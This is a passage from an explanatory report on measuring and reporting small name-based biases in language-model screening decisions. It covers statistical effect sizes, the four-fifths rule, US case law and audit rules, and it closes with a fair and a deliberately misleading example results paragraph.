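$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{q + (1-q)/n}}$$

standard deviations. If everything is luck (*q* = 0), a bias of 0.04 grows to 0.2 after 25 evaluations. If half the variation is stable, it grows only to 0.055 and can never exceed 0.057, because the differences in people's work add up just as steadily as the bias does.

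Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, rebuilt the 1996 simulation and found that its result depends on running it for decades of typical promotion cycles. The result also requires a constant bias, ratings that vary equally within both groups, and employees who leave at random at a low, constant rate. Linking departures more closely to performance reduced the effect of bias.

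They also found that a difference in the spread of ratings can matter more than a difference in the average. This applies to model audits as well. Suppose a model scores applicants with unfamiliar names closer to the middle, so that their average is the same as other applicants' but their standard deviation is 5% smaller. An audit that compares averages would miss this difference. At a cut-off that 5% of other applicants pass, only 4.2% of these applicants would pass, a larger drop than if their average were 0.04 standard deviations lower.

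### Do small effects add up?

Psychologists have argued for years about whether small effects matter, mostly over the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect a social group with positive or negative words. Two reviews found that scores on its racial versions had average correlations of only 0.148 and 0.236 with other measures of bias, including discriminatory behaviour. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) replied that effects this small can still matter to society because they affect either many people at once or the same person repeatedly. Oswald and colleagues (2015) answered that the societal significance was unknown because the argument rested on untested assumptions. NPR's *How Small Inequities Lead To Big Inequalities* (2017) described the question of whether such small effects could explain the large disparities in society as a puzzle.

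The dispute later widened to small effects in general. Funder and Ozer (2019) suggested that a correlation of 0.05, very small for a single event, could have consequences before long. One of their examples is baseball, where a player's skill explains almost none of the variation in a single turn at bat but a great deal over a season. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) called small effects the indispensable foundation of a cumulative psychology. Primbs and colleagues (2023) objected that a small effect isn't important by default. Anvari and colleagues (2023) pointed out that effects can also fade, or provoke a response that cancels them, and asked researchers to give reasons others could check for thinking a small effect matters.

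The formula for repeated evaluations explains why the baseball example works. A single turn at bat is mostly luck, which averages out over hundreds of turns while skill stays the same. When a model screens the same résumé repeatedly, the differences between applicants don't average out, because each résumé stays the same. The model's bias can accumulate through separate stages or repeated rejections, but it hardly grows relative to those differences.

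It is even harder to assume that bias in language models accumulates over decades. An employee may have the same mildly biased manager for ten years, but few companies will use the same version of a model for that long. The bias would have to keep the same direction from one model to the next, and Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap reversed between older and newer models.

The critics are right to ask for evidence that small effects accumulate, but a small effect can do harm without accumulating, as with an 8% loss at one selective cut-off.

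### Does scale make a small effect important?

Using a model on more people raises the number affected by a 3-point difference, but each applicant's chance still falls by the same 3 points. If 1,000 people apply under the less favoured names, 30 fewer are accepted. If 10 million apply, 300,000 fewer are accepted, which is why people often argue that a 3-point difference matters in a widely used model.

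At a larger scale, the model also makes more correct decisions and more decisions affected by its other faults. With an instability floor of 8.7%, about 870,000 of those 10 million people would get a different answer if the company ran the same prompt again. The 300,000 figure therefore can't show that the bias matters more than the model's other faults. A small company whose model has the same bias also treats its applicants no better.

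The total may also overstate the loss to society. If employers have a fixed number of interviews to give, the 300,000 interviews go to other applicants. This is just as unfair to the people who lost them, but anyone adding up the harm has to count the interviews as a transfer between groups.

Scale does affect whether the bias is worth fixing, because retraining a model or testing a new prompt costs roughly the same whether the model screens a thousand people or ten million. A $100,000 correction comes to about $3,300 per lost acceptance at a thousand people and 33 cents at ten million. A developer could reasonably ignore a difference in a pilot project and still have a duty to remove it before a national launch.

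Scale can change an individual's chances when it means that the same model is used repeatedly in decisions about the same person. This was the second of the two routes that Greenwald and colleagues described, and its effect depends on how closely the repeated decisions are related. The total number of decisions doesn't measure that, or even how many decisions each person faces, since ten million decisions could be one each for ten million people or 20 each for half a million.

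### Advice and moral verdicts

Some answers have no cut-off, so a shift affects everyone who follows the advice, not just borderline cases. Suppose users ask a model what salary to request, and its suggestions for a job have a standard deviation of $15,000. A shift of 0.04 standard deviations then changes the suggested salary by $600 for each user. An employee who asks for $600 less, and gets what they ask for, may lose that amount every year.

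A moral verdict can act as advice too. A user might describe a quarrel, ask a model to rate how much they were to blame from 1 to 7, and apologize if the rating is high enough. The cut-off for apologizing differs from person to person. If the cut-offs are spread evenly between 1 and 7, raising the rating by 0.05 changes the behaviour of 0.05/6, or about 0.8%, of the users who act on it. If most users would apologize only at a rating near the top, a shift in the middle of the scale changes almost no decisions.

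If the model says only whether the user was in the wrong, a 3-point difference means that, on balance, three more users in 100 are told they were wrong instead of being told they weren't. How much that matters depends on what they do next. A user who is deciding whether to leave a partner has far more at stake than one who was late for dinner. With medical advice, those three users might stay at home instead of going to hospital.

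Conversation can weaken the effect, because users can argue with the answer, add details or ask a friend. But it can also strengthen the effect, because a chatbot that remembers a user's name may advise that person hundreds of times. If its answers shift in the same direction each time, the user can't compare them with the answers it would have given under a different name.

Some people would consider it unfair to users for a model to judge them more harshly because of their names, even if the difference is too small to change any decision.

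## What size of difference do law and audit rules treat as mattering?

US employment law sets no fixed size at which a difference between groups begins to matter. Since 1978, federal agencies have used a rule of thumb that flags any group whose selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Acceptance rates of 59% and 56% would not be flagged, because the lower rate is about 95% of the higher one. Courts more often ask whether chance could explain the gap, and chance is unlikely to explain a 3-point gap when each group has a few thousand applicants. Both tests compare groups, so neither settles whether a name may change the decision about one person.

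### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1971, the Supreme Court has read it to cover "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking requirement excludes more of one group without a good business reason. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, and three other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. These Guidelines include the four-fifths rule, which applies only to employment.

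According to the EEOC (2024), the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", and generally don't treat a rate above that threshold that way. They usually consider a procedure with an adverse impact discriminatory unless the employer shows that it is valid, for instance because its scores predict job performance.

For selection rates of 59% and 56%, the impact ratio is 56/59, or 0.949. For the ratio to fall below 0.8, the lower rate would have to be under 47.2%, a gap of nearly 12 points. The largest difference in any of the recent audits is about that size, so at this selection rate almost all the differences in those audits would pass.

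The rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct has discouraged one group from applying. A 3-point difference can be statistically significant, but the rule doesn't define "practical". A larger difference may not count if it comes from small numbers and isn't statistically significant. If an employer hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1.

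Chance alone often produces low ratios. If two groups of 50 applicants both have a true selection rate of 20%, one group's observed rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, written when the rule was new, found that it can lead to large errors, both in flagging impacts that don't exist and in missing real ones.

The agencies look first at the whole selection process, and if its overall result shows no adverse impact, they usually don't examine the parts. They could therefore miss a résumé screen that favoured one group if a later interview favoured the other. A process can also fail overall even though each stage would pass on its own, as in the earlier example of five hiring stages.

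Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that courts have generally refused to treat the four-fifths rule as decisive. They call it a mistake to take the rule for the legal definition of discrimination, as many people do. They also consider the rule too crude to identify which practices deserve a closer look.

### The same shift can pass or fail

Because the rule uses a ratio, it becomes stricter as an employer becomes more selective. The table shows how far one group's average score must fall below the other's to bring the impact ratio down to 0.8, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, as in the earlier calculations of pass rates.

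| Selection rate, favoured group | Selection rate, other group | Gap | Shift in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 18 points | 0.70 SD |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0.25 SD |
| 20% | 16% | 4 points | 0.15 SD |
| 5% | 4% | 1 point | 0.11 SD |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2 points | 0.08 SD |

The rates of 59% and 56% reflect a shift of about 0.077 standard deviations. If the model treated names the same way but the employer selected only 1% of the favoured group, that shift would give a ratio of 0.81. At 0.5%, the ratio would be just under 0.8.

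The result also depends on which outcome counts as selection. If 97% of one group and 96% of another pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.99. But the ratio of their failure rates, 3% and 4%, is 0.75.

The First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court ruling on police drug tests, has a starker example. Suppose a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers dismisses 90 Black officers and no white ones. Then 82% of the Black officers and 100% of the white officers keep their jobs, which passes the four-fifths rule. Comparing dismissal rates instead would flag this policy, but it would also flag the dismissal of a single Black officer. Giving a raise to 12 white officers (1%) and three Black officers (0.6%) would fail the rule, although it would affect far fewer people and do less harm.

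### Two or three standard deviations

Courts mostly rely on statistical significance. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court said that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" between expected and actual numbers would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Later that year, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, it applied the same idea to the hiring of teachers. Courts use "standard deviation" here to mean the standard error, so two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of just under 0.05. According to the First Circuit, most federal courts have settled on the 0.05 threshold in disparate-impact cases.

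Real applicants don't come in matched pairs, so the correct formula for comparing their rates is the one for two independent groups, which gives the wrong interval for paired prompts. With rates of 59% and 56%, the difference reaches 1.96 standard deviations at about 2,100 applicants per group. The next table compares the two tests on constructed examples.

| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Below four-fifths? | Standard deviations |
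|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% and 47% | 0.797 | Yes | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 59% and 56% | 0.949 | No | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 59% and 56% | 0.949 | No | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 59.0% and 58.8% | 0.997 | No | 2.9 |

A test that counts only standard deviations flags smaller and smaller differences as an employer collects more data. The First Circuit illustrates this with a coin that lands on tails 50.1% of the time in a million flips. That is two standard deviations from a fair result, but only one more tail per thousand flips than expected.

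### Does the difference also have to be large?

Appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must also show that a disparity is large enough to matter in practice. In the Boston case, the police department tested officers' and cadets' hair for drugs every year. From 1999 to 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black employees were positive for cocaine (1.3%), compared with 30 of 10,835 tests on white employees (0.3%). The gap was about 1 percentage point, but more than seven standard deviations. The impact ratio for pass rates was 0.99. The trial court ruled for the department because it considered the difference too small to have practical significance.

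The First Circuit reversed that part of the ruling in 2014. It acknowledged several reasons to consider the size of a disparity. The Guidelines refer to practical significance, a tiny disparity is unlikely to conceal deliberate discrimination, and it is hard to be confident that a different practice would reduce an already small disparity. But the judges knew of no accepted way to measure practical significance and worried that courts would end up with a "know-it-when-you-see-it standard".

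They also argued that a percentage alone can't show how much a disparity matters. One component of a promotion test affects each employee less than a drug test that can get an officer fired. In a later appeal, the First Circuit noted that nine of the plaintiffs had lost a job or a job offer.

The court saw less need for a size requirement because other steps already filter out many small disparities. A small disparity is rarely statistically significant unless the sample is large, and an employer can still defend a practice by showing that it is job-related.

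The figure of seven standard deviations assumes that all the test results were independent, but many officers took the test in several years. The department raised this objection but didn't develop it enough for the court to consider. The objection probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, because nobody could have taken more than eight annual tests. The design effect therefore can't exceed eight, and a design effect of eight would still leave about 2.5 standard deviations.

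Other appeals courts have given more weight to size. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit found no disparate impact when a disparity was statistically significant but "of limited magnitude". The Fifth Circuit called a 4.5-point difference trivial in *Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D.* (1993), and the Tenth Circuit also considered more than statistical significance in *Apsley v. Boeing* (2012). A case based on a 3-point difference among real applicants could therefore get past the first step in Boston but fail in Texas.

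### What New York City requires auditors to compute

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, then divides each share by the highest one.

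Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish a summary of the results, but it sets no minimum ratio and requires no significance test, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has still complied.

An impact ratio calculated at the median can understate the effect of a small shift at a higher cut-off. With a shift of 0.11 standard deviations, the ratio is about 0.92 at the median but 0.80 among the top 5%. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could therefore publish a ratio of 0.92 when the ratio at its own cut-off is 0.80. Coarse ratings can also hide bias. If the median rating is 4 out of 5, only applicants rated 5 are above it, so the ratio would not reflect a bias that moves people from 4 to 3.

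Comparing many groups creates the opposite problem, because chance alone can produce a low impact ratio. Suppose the seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes form fourteen groups of 200 applicants each, and the tool selects 20% of every group in the long run. The highest observed rate would typically be near 25% and the lowest near 15%, for an impact ratio of about 0.6. The auditor may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data, but each group in this example has about 7%.

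### Equal group outcomes and equal treatment

Impact ratios among real applicants reflect every difference between the groups that affects the decision, including their qualifications and experience. Paired prompts differ only in the name, so they measure only its effect. A model can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose a model accepts 80% of applicants with a certain degree and 40% of everyone else, regardless of name. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B have the degree, the model accepts 64% of group A and 48% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.75, even though changing a name never changes a decision.

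Now suppose that group B's applicants are slightly stronger, so the model would accept 62% of them if they had group A's names. Their own names lower that rate by 3 points to 59%, the same as group A's rate. The impact ratio is 1, but a paired audit would find the 3-point penalty.

The two measurements roughly correspond to two kinds of legal claim. Disparate impact concerns neutral practices with unequal results, while disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Title VII protects "any individual" from discrimination "because of" race. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, cites a Supreme Court decision under which "because of" requires a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would have been different without that cause. Paired prompts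 test something close to this, although they change a name rather than race itself.

The four-fifths rule therefore does not permit employers to treat individuals slightly worse. An employer that deliberately rejected three in every hundred Black applicants because of their race could not defend itself by citing an impact ratio of 0.949.

In the constructed audit of 2,000 pairs, the model rejected 880 applicants under name B, 60 more than under name A. If that difference is real, the name changed the outcome for at least about 60 of those 880 applicants (7%). But nobody can tell which ones, because many of the 180 applicants rejected only under name B might also have got a different decision on a second run with the same name.

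It is less clear whether a court would treat this as disparate treatment, which requires proof of intentional discrimination (Paretti, 2025, *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination*). An employer may not know that names affect its model's answers, but it would find it harder to claim ignorance if it kept using the model after an audit revealed the effect.

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII gives majority and minority groups the same protection. The law therefore also applies to differences in favour of women's or minority applicants' names, which many recent audits found.

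### The legal position in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, but the law remains in place. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to stop using disparate-impact theory. The EEOC then planned to close almost all pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025, according to an internal memo that Paretti describes.

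In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to consider race to avoid unequal results. In its view, disparate-impact law should serve only to uncover likely intentional discrimination. A plaintiff would have to show that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. The Justice Department presented the opinion as part of carrying out the 2025 order.

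If courts adopted this view, a 3-point gap among applicants would matter little by itself, because such a small gap is weak evidence of intent. But a paired audit could help a plaintiff prove causation, because it rules out differences in qualifications. Removing names before the model reads the applications would also be an obvious alternative.

The opinion doesn't bind the courts, and the four-fifths rule is still in effect for private employers. On 16 October 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to withdraw the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. These probably include the passages on identifying adverse impact, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The agency's agenda projected that the rule would be published in November and take effect in January 2027. Even then, private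 plaintiffs could bring disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote that liability into Title VII in 1991.

A separate proposal would end the Guidelines' requirement to keep data for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. An employer without such data can't calculate an impact ratio, but could still run a name-substitution test, which doesn't require knowing the race or sex of real applicants.

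Some states are moving the other way. The National Law Review reports that New Jersey has adopted disparate-impact rules that cover automated hiring tools and Illinois has banned uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect in employment. The Illinois ban sets no minimum size for the effect. A federal executive order from December 2025 asserts that federal policy overrides state AI rules, and its effect on these laws is still uncertain.

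The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems until December 2027. Developers will then have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act gives no ratio or percentage at which a difference becomes too large.

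## How should the size of a small effect be reported?

Auditors should report the acceptance rate under each name and the difference between them in percentage points, with a paired confidence interval. Readers can calculate most other measures from the two rates, but they can't recover the rates from those measures. For example, "50% more acceptances" could mean 9% against 6% or 90% against 60%. The same result can sound alarming or trivial depending on the measure, and comparisons between studies go wrong when one uses percentage points and another uses ratios.

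### One result, six numbers

In the constructed audit of 2,000 pairs, the model accepted 59% of cases under name A and 56% under name B. Of the 300 discordant pairs, the model accepted the case only under name A in 180 and only under name B in 120.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 59% − 56% | 3 points |
| Ratio of acceptance rates | 59 / 56 | 1.05 |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 44 / 41 | 1.07 |
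| Odds ratio | (59/41) / (56/44) | 1.13 |
| Paired odds ratio | 180 / 120 | 1.5 |
| Cohen's *h* | difference of arcsines | 0.06 |

The difference in percentage points is the most useful figure for an employer or regulator because it converts directly into a number of people. A 3-point drop means 30 fewer acceptances per 1,000 applicants. But the difference doesn't show what the acceptance rate was to begin with. A 3-point drop reduces an applicant's chances by about 5% if the rate was 59%, but by half if it was 6%.

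A ratio of acceptance rates shows the relative loss, so it is useful to applicants competing for a few places and to lawyers applying the four-fifths rule. It doesn't show how many people are affected, and its value changes if the auditor counts rejections instead of acceptances.

The odds of a yes are its probability divided by the probability of a no. In any single case, the pair favours name A with probability $p_A(1-p_B)$ and name B with probability $p_B(1-p_A)$, so

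$$\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)} = \frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}$$

If the name multiplies the odds by the same factor in every case, the paired odds ratio, 180/120 = 1.5, estimates that factor (95% interval 1.2 to 1.9). This is useful for modeling how strongly a name influences one decision. The ordinary odds ratio is closer to 1 because it compares the two groups as a whole, averaging over strong and weak applicants. Readers can easily mistake a paired odds ratio of 1.5 for 50% more acceptances, when name A received only 5% more.

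Cohen's *h* is useful for planning sample sizes, but it is hard to interpret because it is a difference between arcsine-transformed proportions. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling an *h* of 0.2 small, which would make 0.06 sound negligible.

These measures also respond differently when the audit changes but the name's influence on borderline applicants stays the same. For example, the auditor might add 2,000 applicants whom the model would reject under any name, or 2,000 whom it would always accept. The model might also become less stable, so that another 300 pairs flip, half in each direction.

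| Audit | Difference | Ratio of acceptance rates | Paired odds ratio | Cohen's *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 points | 1.05 | 1.50 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 certain rejections added | 1.5 points | 1.05 | 1.50 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 certain acceptances added | 1.5 points | 1.02 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| 300 more flips, half each way | 3.0 points | 1.05 | 1.22 | 0.06 |

An auditor can therefore halve the difference in points by adding enough applicants whose outcome is certain. The paired odds ratio ignores those applicants, but it falls towards 1 as the model becomes less consistent. It can also be large when few decisions change. For example, in the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 953 to 443 split gives a paired odds ratio of 2.2, although its gap of 2.1 points is smaller than the one here.

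### Is a 50% gap larger than a 3-point gap?

The best-known figure in this field is a ratio from *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, for which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The callback rate for White-sounding names was therefore 50% higher, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. Summaries such as the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) usually quote the 50%.

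Arcuschin and colleagues found an average effect of 3.4 percentage points, slightly more than the 3.2 among human employers. Yet they write that their effects of 2 to 5 points are smaller than these "50% callback gaps". They suggest this is because they had filtered out biases that the models openly discussed and because step-by-step reasoning tends to reduce bias. Both may be true, but their average effect is not smaller when both are measured in percentage points.

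In relative terms, the comparison depends on the models' acceptance rates. The published confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of these rates, because the formula behind the intervals ignores pairing and depends mainly on the acceptance rate and the number of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for ethnic minority applicants 6 percentage points more often, and the width of the confidence interval for that difference implies an average approval rate of about 30% or about 70%, since both give the same width. The ratio between the two groups' approval rates is then about 1.2 or 1.1, well below 1.5.

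But the same model preferred Black-sounding names in hiring by 3.7 points, with an interval so much narrower that it must have accepted either at most about 6% of candidates or at least about 94%. If it accepted 94%, the ratio between the two groups' acceptance rates is only 1.04. If it accepted 6%, the rates were roughly 7.5% and 3.8%, a ratio of about 2, which is larger than the human gap. The lower rate seems more likely, since Karvonen and Marks found that this model rejected almost everyone when told to be selective.

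A later experiment on employers shows how much the base rate matters. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, which contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The paper compares this gap with those found by Nunley and colleagues and by Agan and Starr. The table's rates for those two experiments are approximate because they come from the gaps and percentages the paper quotes.

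| Experiment | White names | Black names | Difference | Relative to Black rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 points | 50% |
| Agan and Starr | 13% | 10% | 2.4 points | 23% |
| Nunley and colleagues | 18% | 15% | 2.6 points | 17% |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 points | 9% |

The relative gap falls from 50% to 9% as callbacks become more common, while the absolute gap stays between 2.1 and 3.2 percentage points. Kline and colleagues attribute their smaller relative gap to a higher contact rate and a similar absolute gap. They also suggest that very large employers may be less biased.

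The employers in the earliest study may still have given names more weight. If callbacks depend on a cut-off in normally distributed scores, the gap in that study corresponds to a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the large companies and 0.08 for the constructed audit. A claim that language models are less biased than employers were in 2001 could therefore be right, but comparing 3 points with 50% can't establish it, because the first is an absolute difference and the second is a relative one. On the *h* scale, the 50% gap is only 0.12, which is below the 0.2 that Cohen's convention calls small, even though it is one of the best-known results on hiring discrimination.

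Bertrand and Mullainathan also expressed their gap in years of work experience. An extra year on a résumé raised the callback rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a White-sounding name had the same effect as about eight more years of experience. A model auditor could make the same comparison by varying experience as well as names. The result needs careful interpretation, because the name effect will equal a huge number of years if experience has little effect on the model's output.

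### Log-odds near 0% and 100%

Researchers who analyse yes-or-no decisions with logistic regression usually get their results in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds treat acceptance and rejection symmetrically. In the earlier example, 97% of one group and 96% of another pass a background check, and the odds ratio is 1.35 in favour of the first group whether the researcher counts passes or failures.

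A small shift β in log-odds changes the acceptance rate by about β*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting rate. The effect on decisions is therefore largest when *p* is 50% and almost disappears near 0% and 100%. The table applies the odds ratio of 1.13 from the constructed audit to other starting rates. The last column shows how much a fixed gain of 3 points would change the odds at each rate.

| Starting rate | Gain if odds rise by a factor of 1.13 | Odds ratio for a gain of 3 points |
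|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 4.1 |
| 5% | 0.6 points | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.1 points | 1.13 |
| 96% | 0.4 points | 4.1 |

Odds ratios also become unstable when acceptance rates are close to 0% or 100%. If a model accepts one of 2,000 applicants under one name and three under the other, the odds triple because of two decisions. If it accepts none under the first name, the odds ratio is infinite. Some auditors measure the probability a model assigns to "yes" instead of its decisions. They can find that the odds double because this probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, a change that would never alter an answer at temperature 0.

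Odds cause confusion even at moderate rates. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the contact rate was about 2 percentage points lower for applicants with Black names than for applicants with White names. The same gap can be reported as an 8% lower contact rate for Black names, a 9% higher contact rate for White names, or, using a logistic regression, roughly 12% lower odds for Black names.

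### Standardised effects need a stated denominator

A rating has no natural unit, so auditors often divide the average difference by one of several standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran found that hiring ratings were 0.047 points higher for Black names. They divided this by the standard deviation of the ratings, 1.32, and reported a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. The table compares this denominator with two others, whose values are illustrative.

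| Denominator | Standard deviation | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1.32 | 0.04 |
| Paired differences | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Run-to-run noise | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The same shift could be reported as 0.04 in one audit and 0.31 in another, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the second model was about eight times as biased.

The standard deviation of the ratings depends on which applicants the auditor chose. An audit that used only middling applications might halve the standard deviation, which would double the standardised effect without any change in the model. Morla and colleagues had a similar problem. They used to emphasize that demographic group explained at most 0.74% of the variance in scores, but they now consider that figure misleading because differences between the profiles they had written accounted for 77% to 100% of the variance, and almost any demographic effect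 would look negligible by comparison.

Dividing by run-to-run noise has the opposite problem when a model is very consistent, because it can make a small difference look large. In one hiring condition, where the model could ask for more information, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six demographic groups averaged 13.3 points out of 100 for Claude Haiku and 1.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Divided by the spread that noise alone would produce, Haiku's gap was 0.88 and Llama's was 17. Morla and colleagues leave Llama's ratio out of their summary because the model hardly varied between runs.

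The standard deviation of the paired differences is the right choice for calculating sample sizes, but it mixes noise with real variation in the effect. A paper can best show readers how large a shift is by reporting it in rating points and counting how many decisions it changes at the company's cut-off.

That count can suggest a much larger effect than the scores do. In one of Morla and colleagues' hiring tests, Claude Sonnet's average scores for the six groups lay within 2.7 points of each other on a 100-point scale. But with 24 profiles run twice for each group, it accepted 31 of 48 applications with Black women's names (64.6%) and 24 of 48 with White men's names (50.0%), an impact ratio of 0.77. Reporting only the score gap would make the result sound trivial, while reporting only the ratio would hide that it rests on a difference of seven acceptances.

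### An average needs its spread

An average effect can be close to zero even when names matter a lot in individual decisions. Kline and colleagues found no significant average gap between men and women, but the gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some favoured men and others favoured women. The average racial gap was 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

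Averages over several language models can mislead in the same way, since a company normally uses only one of them. Vohra and Ravikiran report a hiring advantage of 0.04 standard deviations pooled across five models, whose individual estimates ranged from −0.01 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.07 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The intervals are wide, so some of that range is chance, and each model's estimate needs its own interval.

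The same applies to names and cases. Vohra and Ravikiran report that leaving out any one pair of first and last names, or any one application, changed each of their main results by at most 0.02 standard deviations. A change of 0.02 is half the size of the hiring advantage. In Morla and colleagues' data, removing the name Allison Schroeder changed Haiku's average gap between the highest and lowest group scores by 3.3 points in one hiring condition.

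Differences between kinds of case can also come from chance. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 2.3 points among weaker résumés and 4.1 among stronger ones, and concluded that better qualifications helped White applicants more. Their p-values imply a standard error of about 1.6 points for the 1.8-point difference between those gaps, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the gap depends on résumé quality.

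Reports should also include the share of cases near the decision boundary, because an average over all cases can make the effect on borderline applicants look too small. Of the 1,323 job advertisements in the Boston and Chicago experiment, 1,103 produced no callbacks for anyone. The other 220 produced 235 callbacks for White names and 157 for Black names. If the researchers had sent two résumés of each kind to every one of those employers, the callback rates would be 53% and 36%, a gap of 18 points instead of 3.2. (They sent some employers only one of each, which would make the gap slightly larger.)

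Similarly, if only 400 of the 2,000 cases in the constructed audit were borderline, the 60 lost acceptances would be a drop of 15 percentage points among those 400. An auditor can estimate the borderline share by running each case several times under one name and counting the cases whose answer varies. Answers rarely vary at temperature 0, so the auditor can instead count the cases whose scores or probabilities are close to the cut-off.

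### What to report

- The effect in decision units, such as acceptances per 1,000 applicants, with both acceptance rates. Readers can then calculate any ratio they need.
- A paired confidence interval that allows for clustering, with the number of pairs that flipped in each direction. Rates of 59% and 56% alone don't determine the interval.
- The number of distinct cases and names, because thousands of prompts can come from only a few of each.
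- The instability floor, so that readers don't mistake ordinary run-to-run changes for an effect of the names.
- The minimum detectable effect, in the same units as the result. For hiring ratings, Vohra and Ravikiran's was 0.064 points, which is larger than the 0.047 they observed.
- The number of tests, including any that the auditor dropped, and the correction for them. Morla and colleagues disclose that four of their results are significant under the grouping of tests they chose, six under the grouping they had originally planned, and three under a stricter correction.
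- The smallest effect of interest, with the reason for it and the date the auditor fixed it. Otherwise the auditor can choose a threshold that suits the result.
- The model version, settings and dates. Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning off, but Gemini's interface didn't allow this, so Gemini used an average of 327 tokens of reasoning per request. Without such details, nobody can tell whether a later audit disagrees because the model changed.

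### A good results paragraph and a misleading one

Suppose name A in the constructed audit sounds White and name B sounds Black. The following paragraph reports the result fairly. Its model details, instability floor, split by type of job and smallest effect of interest are invented, like the rest of the example.

> On 3 March, the auditors sent 2,000 different job applications to version 2.1 of the screening model, once under name A and once under name B, at temperature 0.7 with reasoning off. The model accepted 59% under name A and 56% under name B, a difference of 3.0 percentage points (95% paired interval 1.3 to 4.7), or 30 fewer acceptances per 1,000 applicants under name B. The decision differed in 300 pairs, with 180 favouring name A and 120 favouring name B. When the auditors repeated the prompts under the same name, 14% of decisions changed, so instability could explain most of the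 300 differences, but not why more of them favoured name A. The gap was 2.4 points for 1,000 office jobs and 3.6 points for 1,000 sales jobs (intervals about ±2.4 points each). The audit had 80% power to detect a difference of 2.4 points, and the auditors planned and ran only this one test. The employer had decided in advance that a loss of 20 acceptances per 1,000 would justify rewriting the prompt. The estimated loss of 30 exceeds that threshold, but the interval extends down to 13. Because the audit used one name per group, the result may not extend to other names.

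The next paragraph uses the same data.

An audit of 4,000 prompts found statistically significant racial bias (p < 0.001). Race changed the model's decision in 15% of cases. White applicants had 50% higher odds of acceptance, matching the 50% gap among human employers. At a company with 10 million applicants, the model would wrongly reject 300,000 people.

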